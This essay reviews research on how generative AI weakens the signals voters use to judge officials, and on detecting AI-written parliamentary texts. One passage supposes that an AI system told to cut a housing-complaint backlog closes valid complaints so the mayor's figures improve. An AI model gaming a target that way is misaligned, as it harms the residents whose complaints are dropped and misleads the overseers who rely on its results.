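People whose work no longer shows their ability may turn to work that still does. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied programmers at listed US companies that publish some of their code on GitHub, where other employers can read it. In June 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Some of the programmers used languages in which AI is especially helpful, and Ye compared them with programmers who used other languages.

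Coding activity rose about 9% more among experienced programmers than among junior ones, although many studies find that juniors gain most from AI. Juniors led more original projects instead. Ye argues that ordinary code had become weaker evidence of a junior's ability, while experienced programmers already had a record. Job moves support this explanation. Among juniors who changed companies, the more innovative moved up and those who mainly wrote code moved down. Ye found no such pattern in moves within a company, where managers already knew how good their programmers were.

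Public code probably exaggerates the effect, because programmers often publish it to impress. Politicians also choose much of their work with an audience in mind. A new councillor might propose fewer motions and spend the time settling a dispute between residents and a developer. This would benefit the town, but it would help voters judge him only if they heard about it.

People also change how they use AI when others can see them using it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers to identify objects in blurred images. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would later help decide which of them to rehire at double the pay. The specialist would see how many answers each worker got right and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

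Workers in the second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same help. The AI system was right 85% of the time, so a worker who always followed it would have done better than the average in either group. Almog also asked workers which quality they wanted their public reviews to emphasise, and those whose use of AI would be visible were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

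The workers' fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of them to rate others, they lowered ratings slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, even though the raters' own pay depended only on accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good records did not remove the effect either.

An official who has to disclose his use of AI may likewise use it too little, even where it would help the people he serves. Prat identified this danger in showing voters an official's actions as well as their results. Almog cites related evidence from American courts, where Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently under greater public scrutiny. But that scrutiny was closely tied to the timing of re-election, so the study can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of wanting to keep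 the job.

Delegation to AI can also affect honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. They sought more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. A mayor might similarly tell an AI system to cut the backlog of housing complaints and not ask how. If it closed valid complaints, his figures would improve, but even a full record of his instructions would contain only a request to cut the backlog. Voters would then find it harder to judge his values. The experiments did not involve elected officials, who have more to lose if someone uncovers the cheating.

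### From employers to voters

Employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to well-tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch, although they could not tell which ones AI had written. Even employers who had never hired on the platform made this adjustment. Voters may therefore need only a general awareness of AI to become less impressed by a polished speech.

Voters will probably adjust less accurately than employers do. An employer who chooses badly pays for poor work, and most employers soon have to hire again. Voters choose only every few years, and one vote almost never decides the result, so they have little reason to work out how much AI has contributed. In this respect they are more like the inexperienced employers, who discounted tailoring by 29%, than the experienced ones, who discounted it by 51%.

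Officials who use AI would benefit if voters only partly discounted what it adds to their work. In the worked example, an official who uses AI has an even chance of re-election if voters fully allow for what AI adds. If they allow for only half of it, his chance is 67%, whatever they would have thought of his unaided work.

Employers also had reviews from past clients for every applicant with a history on the platform, and Cui and colleagues found no drop in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. They warn that the loss could be greater where such evidence is scarce, as it is for people seeking their first job. In an election, voters could similarly judge an incumbent by his record, but a challenger who has never held office has no such record, like a first-time applicant. If voters stop learning from what candidates write, newcomers will find it harder to show that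 they would do better.

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers hired weaker workers but came out very slightly ahead, because the average winning bid fell from about $108 to $103. Voters get no such compensation for a weaker mayor, because his salary is fixed and doesn't fall when they become unsure of his ability. An election that selected officials as badly as the simulated market selected workers would therefore be worse for voters than the simulated market was for employers.

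However, voters can usually see a candidate's party label, and freelancers have no equivalent. The label indicates something about the candidate's values, and AI does not change that. Voters who would choose by party anyway lose little when speeches become less informative. The loss should be greatest in primaries and nonpartisan local elections, where labels don't help and voters have to compare the candidates themselves.

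Much of what officials write also serves a different purpose from a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing meant to persuade, where AI can destroy a useful signal, from writing meant to inform, where AI can make the information better and easier to produce. Job applications and campaign speeches are nearly all persuasion, but a letter explaining to a pensioner how to claim a missing payment is mostly information. If AI makes that letter clearer, the pensioner benefits, even though the letter is now weaker evidence of her representative's effort.

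## What information voters use to judge officials

AI can weaken accountability only by making the signals that voters use less informative. The employers on Freelancer.com read cover letters because they had little else to go on, but voters may know that the economy is growing, that auditors caught the mayor overpaying a contractor, or which party the mayor belongs to. Voters who never read the mayor's speeches lose no information if AI starts to write them. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much each kind of signal influences votes and how much of it AI can produce.

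### Outcomes

Scores of studies in the United States and elsewhere have found that voters tend to re-elect incumbents in good economic times and remove them in bad ones. But growth has so many causes that it may be poor evidence of an official's competence. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) therefore examines federal spending on natural disasters, a policy whose effects are easier to isolate. It compares that spending in 3,141 US counties with the counties' presidential election results from 1988 to 2004.

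Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, most of which was direct payments, but on average did not reward it for preparation, such as flood protection. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparation prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. People notice a cheque, but they can't see the damage that a flood wall prevented, and the benefit may come under another president. Officials who do preventive work well get little credit for it, with or without AI.

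Voters may also punish officials for bad luck. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and holidaymakers stayed away from the beach resorts. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, defend their estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about 3 percentage points of the vote in the four main beach counties that autumn. They use the term "blind retrospection" for voters punishing incumbents for hardship without asking whether the incumbents caused it.

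Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, studied all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about 0.5 percentage points in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They also repeated the 1916 New Jersey comparison of coastal and inland counties for nearly 600 combinations of state and election without a shark attack. In 32% of them, the difference was at least as large as in New Jersey in 1916.

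Achen and Bartels reply that they never expected shark attacks to matter in general, but that the 1916 attacks ruined a holiday season and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. But if a gap that large appears a third of the time without any sharks, the New Jersey case is weak evidence. Achen and Bartels's study of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century is stronger evidence. It found that voters punished incumbents most of the time, though by very different amounts, and Fowler and Hall do not address it. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, on the Journal of Politics blog, reports that a re-test of a similar claim about college football found games probably have no effect.

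Voters may be reasoning well even when disasters lose incumbents votes, as Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg explain in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018). Suppose voters think that their mayor has a two-in-three chance of being good at the job and that any challenger has a one-in-two chance. In a year without a storm, they learn nothing about the town's drains or emergency plans, so they always re-elect the mayor. After a hurricane, everyone can see whether the town was ready, and voters keep the good mayors and dismiss the others. A researcher would find that hurricanes cause a third of mayors to lose their jobs, although no voter blamed a mayor for the weather. If voters had started with a higher opinion of challengers than of the mayor, hurricanes would have helped incumbents.

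Outcomes are hard to fake with AI. An AI system can write an emergency plan that reads as well as a tested one, but writing the plan doesn't clear the drains. AI affects outcomes mainly by actually changing them. When it helps produce a good result, the town is better off, but as with the mayor's road, the result may be weaker evidence of the mayor's ability.

### Effort and ability in the outcomes

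Voters who judge officials by outcomes seem to get better officials. The evidence Alt and colleagues gathered on US governors also helps to explain a change in Besley and Anne Case's results. Besley and Case found that, between 1950 and 1986, governors who could not run again taxed and spent more than those who could, but the difference faded when they extended their data to the mid-1990s.

Alt and colleagues point out that nearly a third of the states had meanwhile replaced one-term limits with two-term limits. In the earlier decades, many governors barred from running again were in their first term, whereas most of the later ones had already won re-election once. The later governors had just as little electoral reason to work hard in their last term, but voters had already removed many of the weakest, which made up for the missing incentive.

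Whether effort or ability matters more varies with the office. Alt and colleagues cite one study that found higher pay improved the performance of Italian mayors, mostly by attracting more competent people. Another study they cite found that judges who face partisan elections pass harsher sentences, mostly because their incentives differ.

A simplified version of Alt and colleagues' model shows how AI could affect selection and effort differently. In the model, half of new governors are able and the rest are weak. Weak governors never achieve a good outcome, while able ones always do if they work hard. Suppose able governors who don't work hard still achieve a good outcome 80% of the time.

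- Under a one-term limit nobody works hard, and 40% of terms turn out well.
- If governors can run for a second term, the able ones work hard in their first, and 50% of first terms turn out well. The extra 10 points come from effort.
- Only able governors win a second term. They no longer work hard, but 80% of these terms turn out well. That is 40 points more than under a one-term limit, and the whole difference comes from selection.

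Suppose AI lets weak governors achieve a good outcome 30% of the time. The gain from effort is still 10 points, but the gain from selection falls to about 13, because some weak governors now win re-election and having a weak governor matters less. Researchers could look for this pattern by repeating the comparison once governors or mayors have used AI for several terms.

### Records of conduct

Voters can also judge what an official did with public money, if somebody finds out and tells them. The Brazilian audits by lottery that Slough used began in 2003. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors checked each municipality's accounts and inspected its public works. In São Francisco do Conde, they found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the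 work. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used the lottery to measure how voters respond to such news. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004. Some were audited before the election and others after it, so they could compare mayors with equally bad reports, only some of which voters could have heard about before voting. Where auditors found two corrupt practices, publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or 17%. Where they found three, it cut the chance by almost 14 points.

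The average audit made no significant difference, apparently because voters already assumed some corruption and reacted only to surprises. Local radio made these reactions stronger. In municipalities with one station, mayors with two violations lost 11 points and mayors with clean reports gained 17.

Field experiments in which researchers inform voters have found much less. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a set of trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Before an election, researchers gave randomly chosen voters accurate information about incumbents through flyers, text messages or videos. They classed the information as good or bad news by comparing it with what voters had believed beforehand.

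Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news raised it by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Voters' beliefs about incumbents' performance had almost no correlation with the facts (0.05), so they had plenty to learn. But the information did not change their opinion of incumbents' honesty or effort, which may be why it did not change their votes.

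The International Growth Centre (2019), a research centre that advises governments, describes two earlier cases with similarly limited results. In Mexico, information about corruption reduced votes for the incumbent party but also affected turnout, so challengers gained nothing. In Uganda, researchers scored members of parliament for five years on their work in parliament and in their constituencies. Voters in areas that received the scorecards did not re-elect better performers.

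*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of many experiments and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but none in field experiments, which were run in real elections. Survey respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable, and rejecting a hypothetical candidate has no consequences for them. Field experiments may understate the effect, since some voters never read the flyers about corruption. Surveys may also overstate how much voters would punish officials for using AI.

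Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how many people hear the news at once. Before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, the transparency group Borde Político bought Facebook advertisements about municipal audit results. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2024), in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, randomly divided 128 municipalities into three groups. The advertisements targeted 80% of the electorate in one group, 20% in another and nobody in the third.

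In the areas that the advertisements targeted, the parties of the cleaner half of mayors gained 6 to 7 percentage points, while the parties of the other mayors had no statistically significant loss. Only about 15% of the targeted adults watched for three seconds or more, so roughly two in five of those viewers would have had to switch their votes to produce the gain alone. Conversation probably produced much of it. The gain was 7 to 8 points where the campaign targeted 80% of the electorate and 2 to 3 points where it targeted 20%. In the 80% municipalities, the gain was almost as large in the few areas that the advertisements skipped as in the areas they targeted.

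These results conflict less than they seem to. The Metaketa trials could not rule out a gain of 2 to 3 points. The trials' Mexican team gave flyers to most households in each chosen precinct and found effects in the official returns, though not in its survey. Voters seem to act on a record of conduct when they expect their neighbours to know about it too. Slough's re-analysis of the Brazilian data suggested that how much voters learn from an audit may also depend on the quality of the local bureaucracy.

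AI threatens these records mainly through forged paperwork. Brazilian mayors had used fake receipts and invented firms, and AI could make such documents easier to produce and more convincing. Auditors would be easier to fool if they only read files and didn't check the work itself, such as by measuring a road. An accused mayor could also use AI to publish a fluent rebuttal within an hour. Dunning and colleagues found some signs that politicians try to undermine bad news about themselves, and AI would make that easier. Recorded votes in parliament are much safer because AI can't alter how a member voted.

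### Press coverage

Few voters read audit reports or voting records themselves, so what they know depends heavily on reporters. The effect of reporting is hard to measure, since a newspaper may cover a politician because he is active. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) addresses this problem by comparing newspaper markets with congressional districts. A newspaper whose readers mostly live in one district has good reason to cover that district's representative, while one whose readers are spread over many districts has less reason to cover any of their representatives. When a state redraws its districts, the fit between markets and districts changes for reasons that have little to do with how hard the representative works.

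Where newspaper markets match congressional districts poorly and local coverage falls, voters are less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Representatives with less local coverage appear less often as witnesses before congressional hearings and vote more often with their party. Their districts also receive less federal spending. The press seems to strengthen electoral control as well as inform voters. Snyder and Strömberg found none of these effects for television markets, and warned that accountability would suffer as local newspapers disappeared. State legislators are even less visible. Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics* calls voters' knowledge of them "dismally low".

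Press coverage is moderately exposed to AI. A shrinking newsroom may print press releases almost unchanged, and every office can now use AI to produce as many as it likes. Coverage keeps most of its value if reporters check the claims. Some of the work that coverage encourages is also hard to delegate. A representative can have an AI system draft his testimony, but he still has to turn up and answer questions, and he may still lose his party's support if he votes against it.

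### Messages, explanations and casework

AI can most easily imitate the signals that officials themselves produce. In messages to constituents, members of Congress constantly claim credit for what they have obtained for the district, such as a grant for a fire station. Justin Grimmer, Sean Westwood and Solomon Messing found in *The Impression of Influence* (2014) that constituents do give them credit, and that the number of messages matters more than the amount of money. Several announcements of small grants can therefore earn a member more credit than one announcement of a large grant.

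With AI, an office can send as many messages as it likes. It can announce the same grant when it applies, when the grant is approved, when the first payment arrives and when the project opens, and write a different version of each announcement for every neighbourhood. At first this should help the offices that do it most, whatever they have achieved. Once every office does it, constituents may stop paying attention, as employers did with well-tailored cover letters. Officials who have really obtained something would then find it harder to let people know.

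AI may have less effect than expected on how voters respond to officials' explanations of their votes. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with state legislators who sent constituents letters explaining where they stood on issues. Voters often moved towards their legislator's position, and those who had disagreed with it did not think worse of the legislator. Letters with extensive arguments worked no better than letters with hardly any. If that holds elsewhere, better arguments from an AI system will win an official few extra votes. Voters can still learn something about an official's values from a stated position if the official votes in line with it.

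In casework, AI can make any reply sound attentive, so an attentive tone is no longer evidence that anyone put effort into the case. A constituent who gets her missing pension payment still knows that a person or a system solved the problem. But that is only one voter, and evidence from the Ugandan scorecards suggests that publishing ratings of constituency work does not easily change how others vote.

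### Party and appearance

Voters can use some cues before an official has produced anything, and party is the most important. In Fowler and Hall's data on presidential elections, a county's usual leaning over a twenty-year period and its state's vote in that election together account for about 92% of the variation in the county's vote. Anything particular to the county in that year can account for only the remaining 8%, so local events can explain little of how counties vote for president. Performance could account for more than 8%, because state results themselves respond to the economy and to the candidates.

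Appearance also plays some part in how voters judge candidates. In 2005, the psychologist Alexander Todorov and colleagues found that when people glanced at photographs of two US Senate candidates, the one they thought looked more competent was the winner in about 70% of races. Later research by Matthew Atkinson, Ryan Enos and Seth Hill suggests that much of this pattern exists because competent-looking candidates tend to run in races they have a better chance of winning. AI can improve a campaign photograph, though a good photographer could already do that.

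AI doesn't make party labels less reliable, so voters who stop trusting messages and letters may rely more on those labels. But a mayor can't improve his party label by working harder, so he gains less from effort when voters rely on it more.

### Which signals are most exposed

Exposure to AI depends largely on who produces the signal. Officials can have AI write their messages, but they have less control over what reporters and auditors publish, and hardly any over events such as hurricanes. Nobody has measured exposure directly, so the ranking below, from most to least exposed, is a judgement based on this evidence.

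| Signal | Effect on votes or opinions | What AI can supply | What it can't easily supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-claiming messages | More messages bring more credit | Nearly all of it | The grant itself |
| Replies and casework | Probably confined to the people helped | The letter and some of the follow-up | A decision by the agency concerned |
| Explanations of votes | The position matters more than the arguments | The arguments | The vote |
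| Press coverage | Improves voters' knowledge and representatives' effort | Press releases and quotations | Independent checking |
| Audits and other records | From nothing to about 17 points, depending on the news and its reach | False paperwork and rebuttals | Inspection on site |
| Outcomes | Strong for the economy and disaster relief, absent for preparation | Part of the work behind them | The result, unless the work succeeds |
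| Appearance | Modest | Better pictures | The candidate in person |
| Party | Very strong | Nothing | The label |

The signals at the top of the table matter most for officials about whom voters know little else. Voters would know nearly as much about a president without his newsletters, but newsletters and replies may be most of what they ever see of a state legislator whose district has no local newspaper.

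### Whether voters can use what they see

Losing a signal does not always hurt voters. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita compare voters who see which policy an official chose with voters who notice only how well off they are, which also depends on luck. Suppose half of politicians are moderates, who do what voters want. The others are extremists, who prefer a policy 1.5 units away, to one side or the other depending on their party. Voters' loss is the square of the distance between the policy and what they want. Everyone cares three times as much about the current term of office as about the next, and luck has a standard deviation of 1.

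In the model, an extremist official whose policy is visible to voters can win re-election only by moving all the way to their position. He is unwilling to give up that much, so he enacts the policy he prefers and loses office. If voters can't see the policy, each move towards their position slightly improves his chances. He chooses a policy about 0.9 units from their position and has a 35% chance of re-election. With these numbers, voters' average loss is 0.98 when they see the policy and 0.53 when they don't.

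The advantage reverses if the two terms matter equally. The extremist then gives way completely when voters can see his policy, and the voters' average loss is 0.56, compared with 0.59 when they can't see it. AI-written spin that hides what an official did could therefore be harmless, or even useful, in some cases. But voters in this model still feel the policy's effects and vote accordingly, so the result gives no reason to think spin is harmless when voters have nothing else to go by.

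Voters also differ in how well they can interpret what they see. The political scientist Miriam Golden has studied why incumbents win re-election more often in richer democracies. She found that economic growth improves incumbents' chances only in countries with high literacy, according to *Research Explores How Voter Capacity Shapes Democratic Outcomes* (2026), a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre. She argues that where governments have little money and voters have little education, voters can't tell whether a bad result comes from incompetence, corruption or a lack of funds, so they vote out good politicians along with bad ones. Literacy is correlated with many other features of a country, so it may not be the cause.

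Golden also argues that signs of a bad politician, such as a criminal conviction, are easy to see, while signs of a good one are vague and easy to mimic. AI should widen this difference, because it can help a careless official sound conscientious but can't erase a criminal record. Voters would have to rely more on bad news, which doesn't help them choose between two candidates with clean records. They also may not act on bad news when they have it. In Italy and Pakistan, Golden found that legislators from political dynasties and those with long tenure were more tolerant of corruption, yet they kept winning elections.

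AI may also change how well voters understand policy by changing their jobs. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models citizens who learn about the world mainly through work. In a port, for example, a customs specialist knows about inspections and a terminal operator knows about loading ships, while a coordinator has to understand how the two fit together. The coordinator can usually judge a government plan to expand the port better than either specialist. Candidates in the model work harder to design good policies when voters can recognise them. But employers pay workers for knowledge that is useful in production, not for its value in elections, so an economy can end up with too many specialists for its politics to work well.

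In this model, more people move into coordinating jobs and learn to understand complicated policies if AI takes over specialists' work, but people's jobs and understanding become narrower if it takes over the coordinating. Firms may automate coordination for a small gain in productivity, even when automating specialist work would leave society better off.

Bonomi's survey evidence is consistent with a link between people's work and what they know about policy, but it does not test whether that link affects elections. Dutch workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when the questions matched their occupational knowledge, and people in the euro area with supervisory or strategic duties knew more about inflation and the European Central Bank. Bonomi's model also bases voters' understanding only on what they know from their own work, so it leaves out AI tools that could explain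 a policy to them.

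## How much official text AI writes, and how well this can be detected

AI can produce speeches, letters and messages more easily than other signals, but this matters only if officials use it that way. Parliaments publish much of what their members say and write, so researchers can search these records for signs of AI. Their results range from 2% of texts to more than a quarter, mainly because they studied different kinds of text and counted in different ways.

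### Written statements and motions

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,209 written statements from ministers to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions in the Swedish parliament, dating from 2021 to April 2026.

Suvanto and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI writing by giving it human and AI texts on the same subjects. They took 1,400 human texts in each language, nearly all from 2014 to 2020, before politicians had access to modern AI. Google's Gemini summarised each text and then wrote a new version from the summary alone, except that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the new versions for half of the English texts. A politician who uses AI would probably also start from a few key points.

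The program is a classifier, which means that it sorts texts into classes, here human and AI. It computes

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is the number of times a particular word or pair of words occurs, w is the weight of that word or pair, and α is a constant. A word that occurs 30 times in the AI examples and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5, and training then adjusts it. If s is zero or more, the classifier labels the text as AI-written. "United Kingdom" points towards AI, for instance, and "UK" towards a human author. Anyone can check which words led to a result, which is impossible with most commercial detectors.

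Suvanto and colleagues applied the classifier to each whole text and then to each of its paragraphs. In the second test, they flagged a text if at least one paragraph looked AI-written. They left out paragraphs that were very short or whose totals were too close to zero to be reliable.

| UK period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
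|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026, to April | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26, to April | 6.47% | 9.43% |

None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. Suvanto and colleagues searched them for the names of AI systems and related words, and checked by hand every text that contained one.

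The published rates imply that the UK figures for 2026 cover only about 330 statements. The classifier flagged about seven whole statements and at least one paragraph in 51, so the jump from 0.2% to 2.1% comes from a handful of documents. The Swedish rise is steadier and is based on many more texts. It is hard to say which parliament uses AI more, because AI writing may be easier to recognise in one language than in the other.

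Some accounts of the study describe the texts wrongly. The headline of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) mentions speeches and laws, but the study covered neither. Suvanto and colleagues avoided speeches because transcripts may mix prepared text with spontaneous talk. Edinburgh Napier University's press release, *Calls for greater transparency*, describes the British texts as political proposals, and the paper itself often calls them motions, a term that fits only the Swedish texts.

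Civil servants usually draft ministers' written statements, so AI writing in them mostly reflects how a government department works. Few voters would judge a minister by these statements. A Swedish parliamentary motion carries its proposers' names, so it is closer to what voters might use to judge a member of parliament.

### Correcting for false alarms

The table allows a rough estimate of how many flagged texts are false alarms. The 2021 statements predate ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote all of them. The classifier flagged at least one paragraph in 2.35% of these statements. This is its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly marks as AI-written.

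Suppose that the rate stayed the same in 2026 and that the classifier missed no AI writing. If p is the share of statements that really contain AI writing, the flagged share is p + 0.0235(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.1545 gives

p = (0.1545 − 0.0235)/(1 − 0.0235) = 0.134

or about 13%. The other 87% of statements produce false alarms at a rate of 2.35%, which comes to 2% of all statements. About 13% of the flagged statements are therefore false alarms.

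Statements from 2022 provide a second check, since nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT. The classifier flagged 3.51% of them. If that is the false positive rate, about 12% of the 2026 statements contain AI writing and a fifth of the flags are false. The difference between the two check years is only about nine statements and could be due to chance. With 330 statements in 2026, chance could also easily have put that year's flagged share anywhere between 12% and 19%.

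False alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts when AI use is rare. If the error rate was the same as in 2021, about half of the statements flagged in 2023 were written by people. Edinburgh Napier University reports that 243 of the British texts contained AI-assisted content, but that count includes the years before ChatGPT. By the same calculation, about 95 of them are false alarms.

Accounting for missed texts would raise the estimate. If the classifier caught only 80% of the statements with AI writing, the true share in 2026 would be about 17%. The error rate may also have changed, since a new government took office in July 2024 and its ministers and advisers brought their own phrases. But the change of government could hardly explain why the flagged share nearly doubled between 2025 and early 2026.

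### Speeches and ceremonial remarks

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the full US Congressional Record and the text of every bill introduced since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classified as largely AI-written about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of extensions of remarks, which members submit in writing and don't have to deliver. These extensions are mostly congratulations, commendations and commentary, such as a tribute to a retiring fire chief.

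Counting speeches written with some AI assistance nearly doubles the figure for speeches. Extensions of remarks tend to be written either entirely by AI or entirely by humans. Use was higher in the House than in the Senate and higher among newer members. AI-written speeches were wordier and used "we" rather than "I" more often. They also referred less often to particular bills or other specifics, so a voter who reads one would learn less about what the member has done.

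Decker found no increase in the number of bills members introduced after accounting for how many they had introduced before. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI use in Congress, replied that AI might affect oversight, the quality of legislation or casework for constituents, which a count of bills would not measure.

AI-written text was also more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the two parties. The difference appeared within both parties and remained after Decker controlled for each member's ideology. It was smaller in bills, where it came from resolutions, which mostly express an opinion, rather than from substantive legislation.

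This does not prove that AI moves members to the left, because offices may use AI more for some subjects than for others. A tribute to a community group will sound more progressive than a speech on border security, whoever writes it. Decker suspects that the result comes partly from this and partly from the AI models' own style. He used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to score the ideology of every text. The scores agreed well with standard measures based on members' votes, but Claude might still have scored some features of AI prose as progressive.

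Decker calls the analysis a first pass. Its introduction still includes the claim that AI use spreads as staff move between offices, but he has withdrawn that result. He had tried to track staff moves much as Kao and Ji did, but made a statistical error. After correcting it, he found no evidence that staff take their AI use with them.

The Economist used the AI detector Pangram to compare several English-speaking legislatures in September 2026. It tested speeches, comments and questions of more than 100 words from the official records. Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025 (The Canadian Press, 2026, *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*). Australia's rate was similar, while the British House of Commons had a rate of about 10% and the House of Lords a higher rate than the Commons (Smith, 2026, *MPs increasingly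 relying on digital asbestos*).

The Economist's figures aren't directly comparable with Decker's, because The Economist measured a share of words and Decker measured a share of speeches. The Economist also left out short remarks, which are mostly unscripted, and this probably raised its figures somewhat. The figures were nearly a year old when they were published, and the use of AI has probably grown since.

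Smith, a journalist who covers the Canadian parliament, thought the Canadian figure seemed high. Members there often recite talking points from their leaders' offices, and backbenchers read speeches by civil servants. A detector might mistake such stock phrases for AI writing. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) offers some evidence against this from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Allen ran 300 contributions from before ChatGPT through Pangram, and it flagged none of them, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%.

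The detector Pangram flagged 43 of 300 later Senedd contributions, or 14%. The rate was 1% in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. The flagged texts included prepared answers from government ministers. Allen did not choose the samples to represent all Senedd debate, and he could test only speeches in English. All three counts of spoken remarks rely on Pangram, so a flaw in it would affect them all.

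### Phrases and written questions

Some journalists have simply counted phrases. The British MP Mike Reader and his team play "ChatGPT bingo", listening for expressions such as "I rise to speak in support of". According to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, members of the two Houses had said "I rise to speak" 601 times by late summer 2025, compared with 131 times in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 times in the same period of 2023. The comparison with 2023 is fairer because the 2024 election closed Parliament for several weeks. TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons* reports that the Pimlico Journal found large increases in the use of words such as "underscores" and "streamline" in Commons speeches after ChatGPT's release.

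Phrase counts are easy to understand and repeat, but they can't show who used AI. Members copy one another, and the many who were first elected in 2024 may have picked up the phrase thinking it was proper form. The method also stops working once it becomes known, because members can delete the phrase.

The number of written questions that members put to ministers also doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026), and clerks in the Commons blamed AI. The increase was between 92% and 101% at the departments for health, education, housing and home affairs. However, 2024 is again a low base because of the election. Hansard Society's *Will key Government bills pass by the end of the parliamentary Session?* (2026), a podcast from a group that studies Parliament, suggests that ambitious new MPs may explain part of the rise.

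MPs submitted more than 6,000 written questions after the summer recess of 2026. The Hansard Society's *Andy Burnham's rewired state* gives an estimated cost of £219 per answer, which would bring the total to about £1.3 million. A handful of MPs accounted for a large share of that cost, and a voter who judged diligence by the number of questions would rate them highly. The Commons now has its own AI tool, which finds earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one. Staff still decide whether a question breaks the rules against repetition, according to UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

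The number of bills in Congress has not grown in the same way. One plausible reason is that one person can write a question alone, while a member who wants a bill to advance must persuade colleagues to support it. If so, the amount officials produce will become a less reliable sign of effort first in tasks that used to be mostly writing.

### Whether readers can tell

Most people can't recognise AI writing themselves, so voters would need a detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

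Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of how well people detect AI-generated text, images and voices. Of 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly better than chance. In one of these, participants who knew they might be talking to an AI system were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people without the warning. The review is somewhat too pessimistic, because it calculates margins of error from the number of readers rather than the number of texts they judged. Two admissions raters who identified 97% and 99% of AI-written personal statements therefore don't count as clearly better than chance.

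People who often use AI for writing are much better at detecting AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on articles, half of them written by AI. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five who often used it caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%, though they were only slightly more confident. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

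The experts recognised words that AI often uses, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, which suggests that they would often mistake civil servants' own writing for AI text. The experts also varied, and one caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the model had rewritten its articles to sound more human. All the models in that study are now old, so the same readers might not do as well today.

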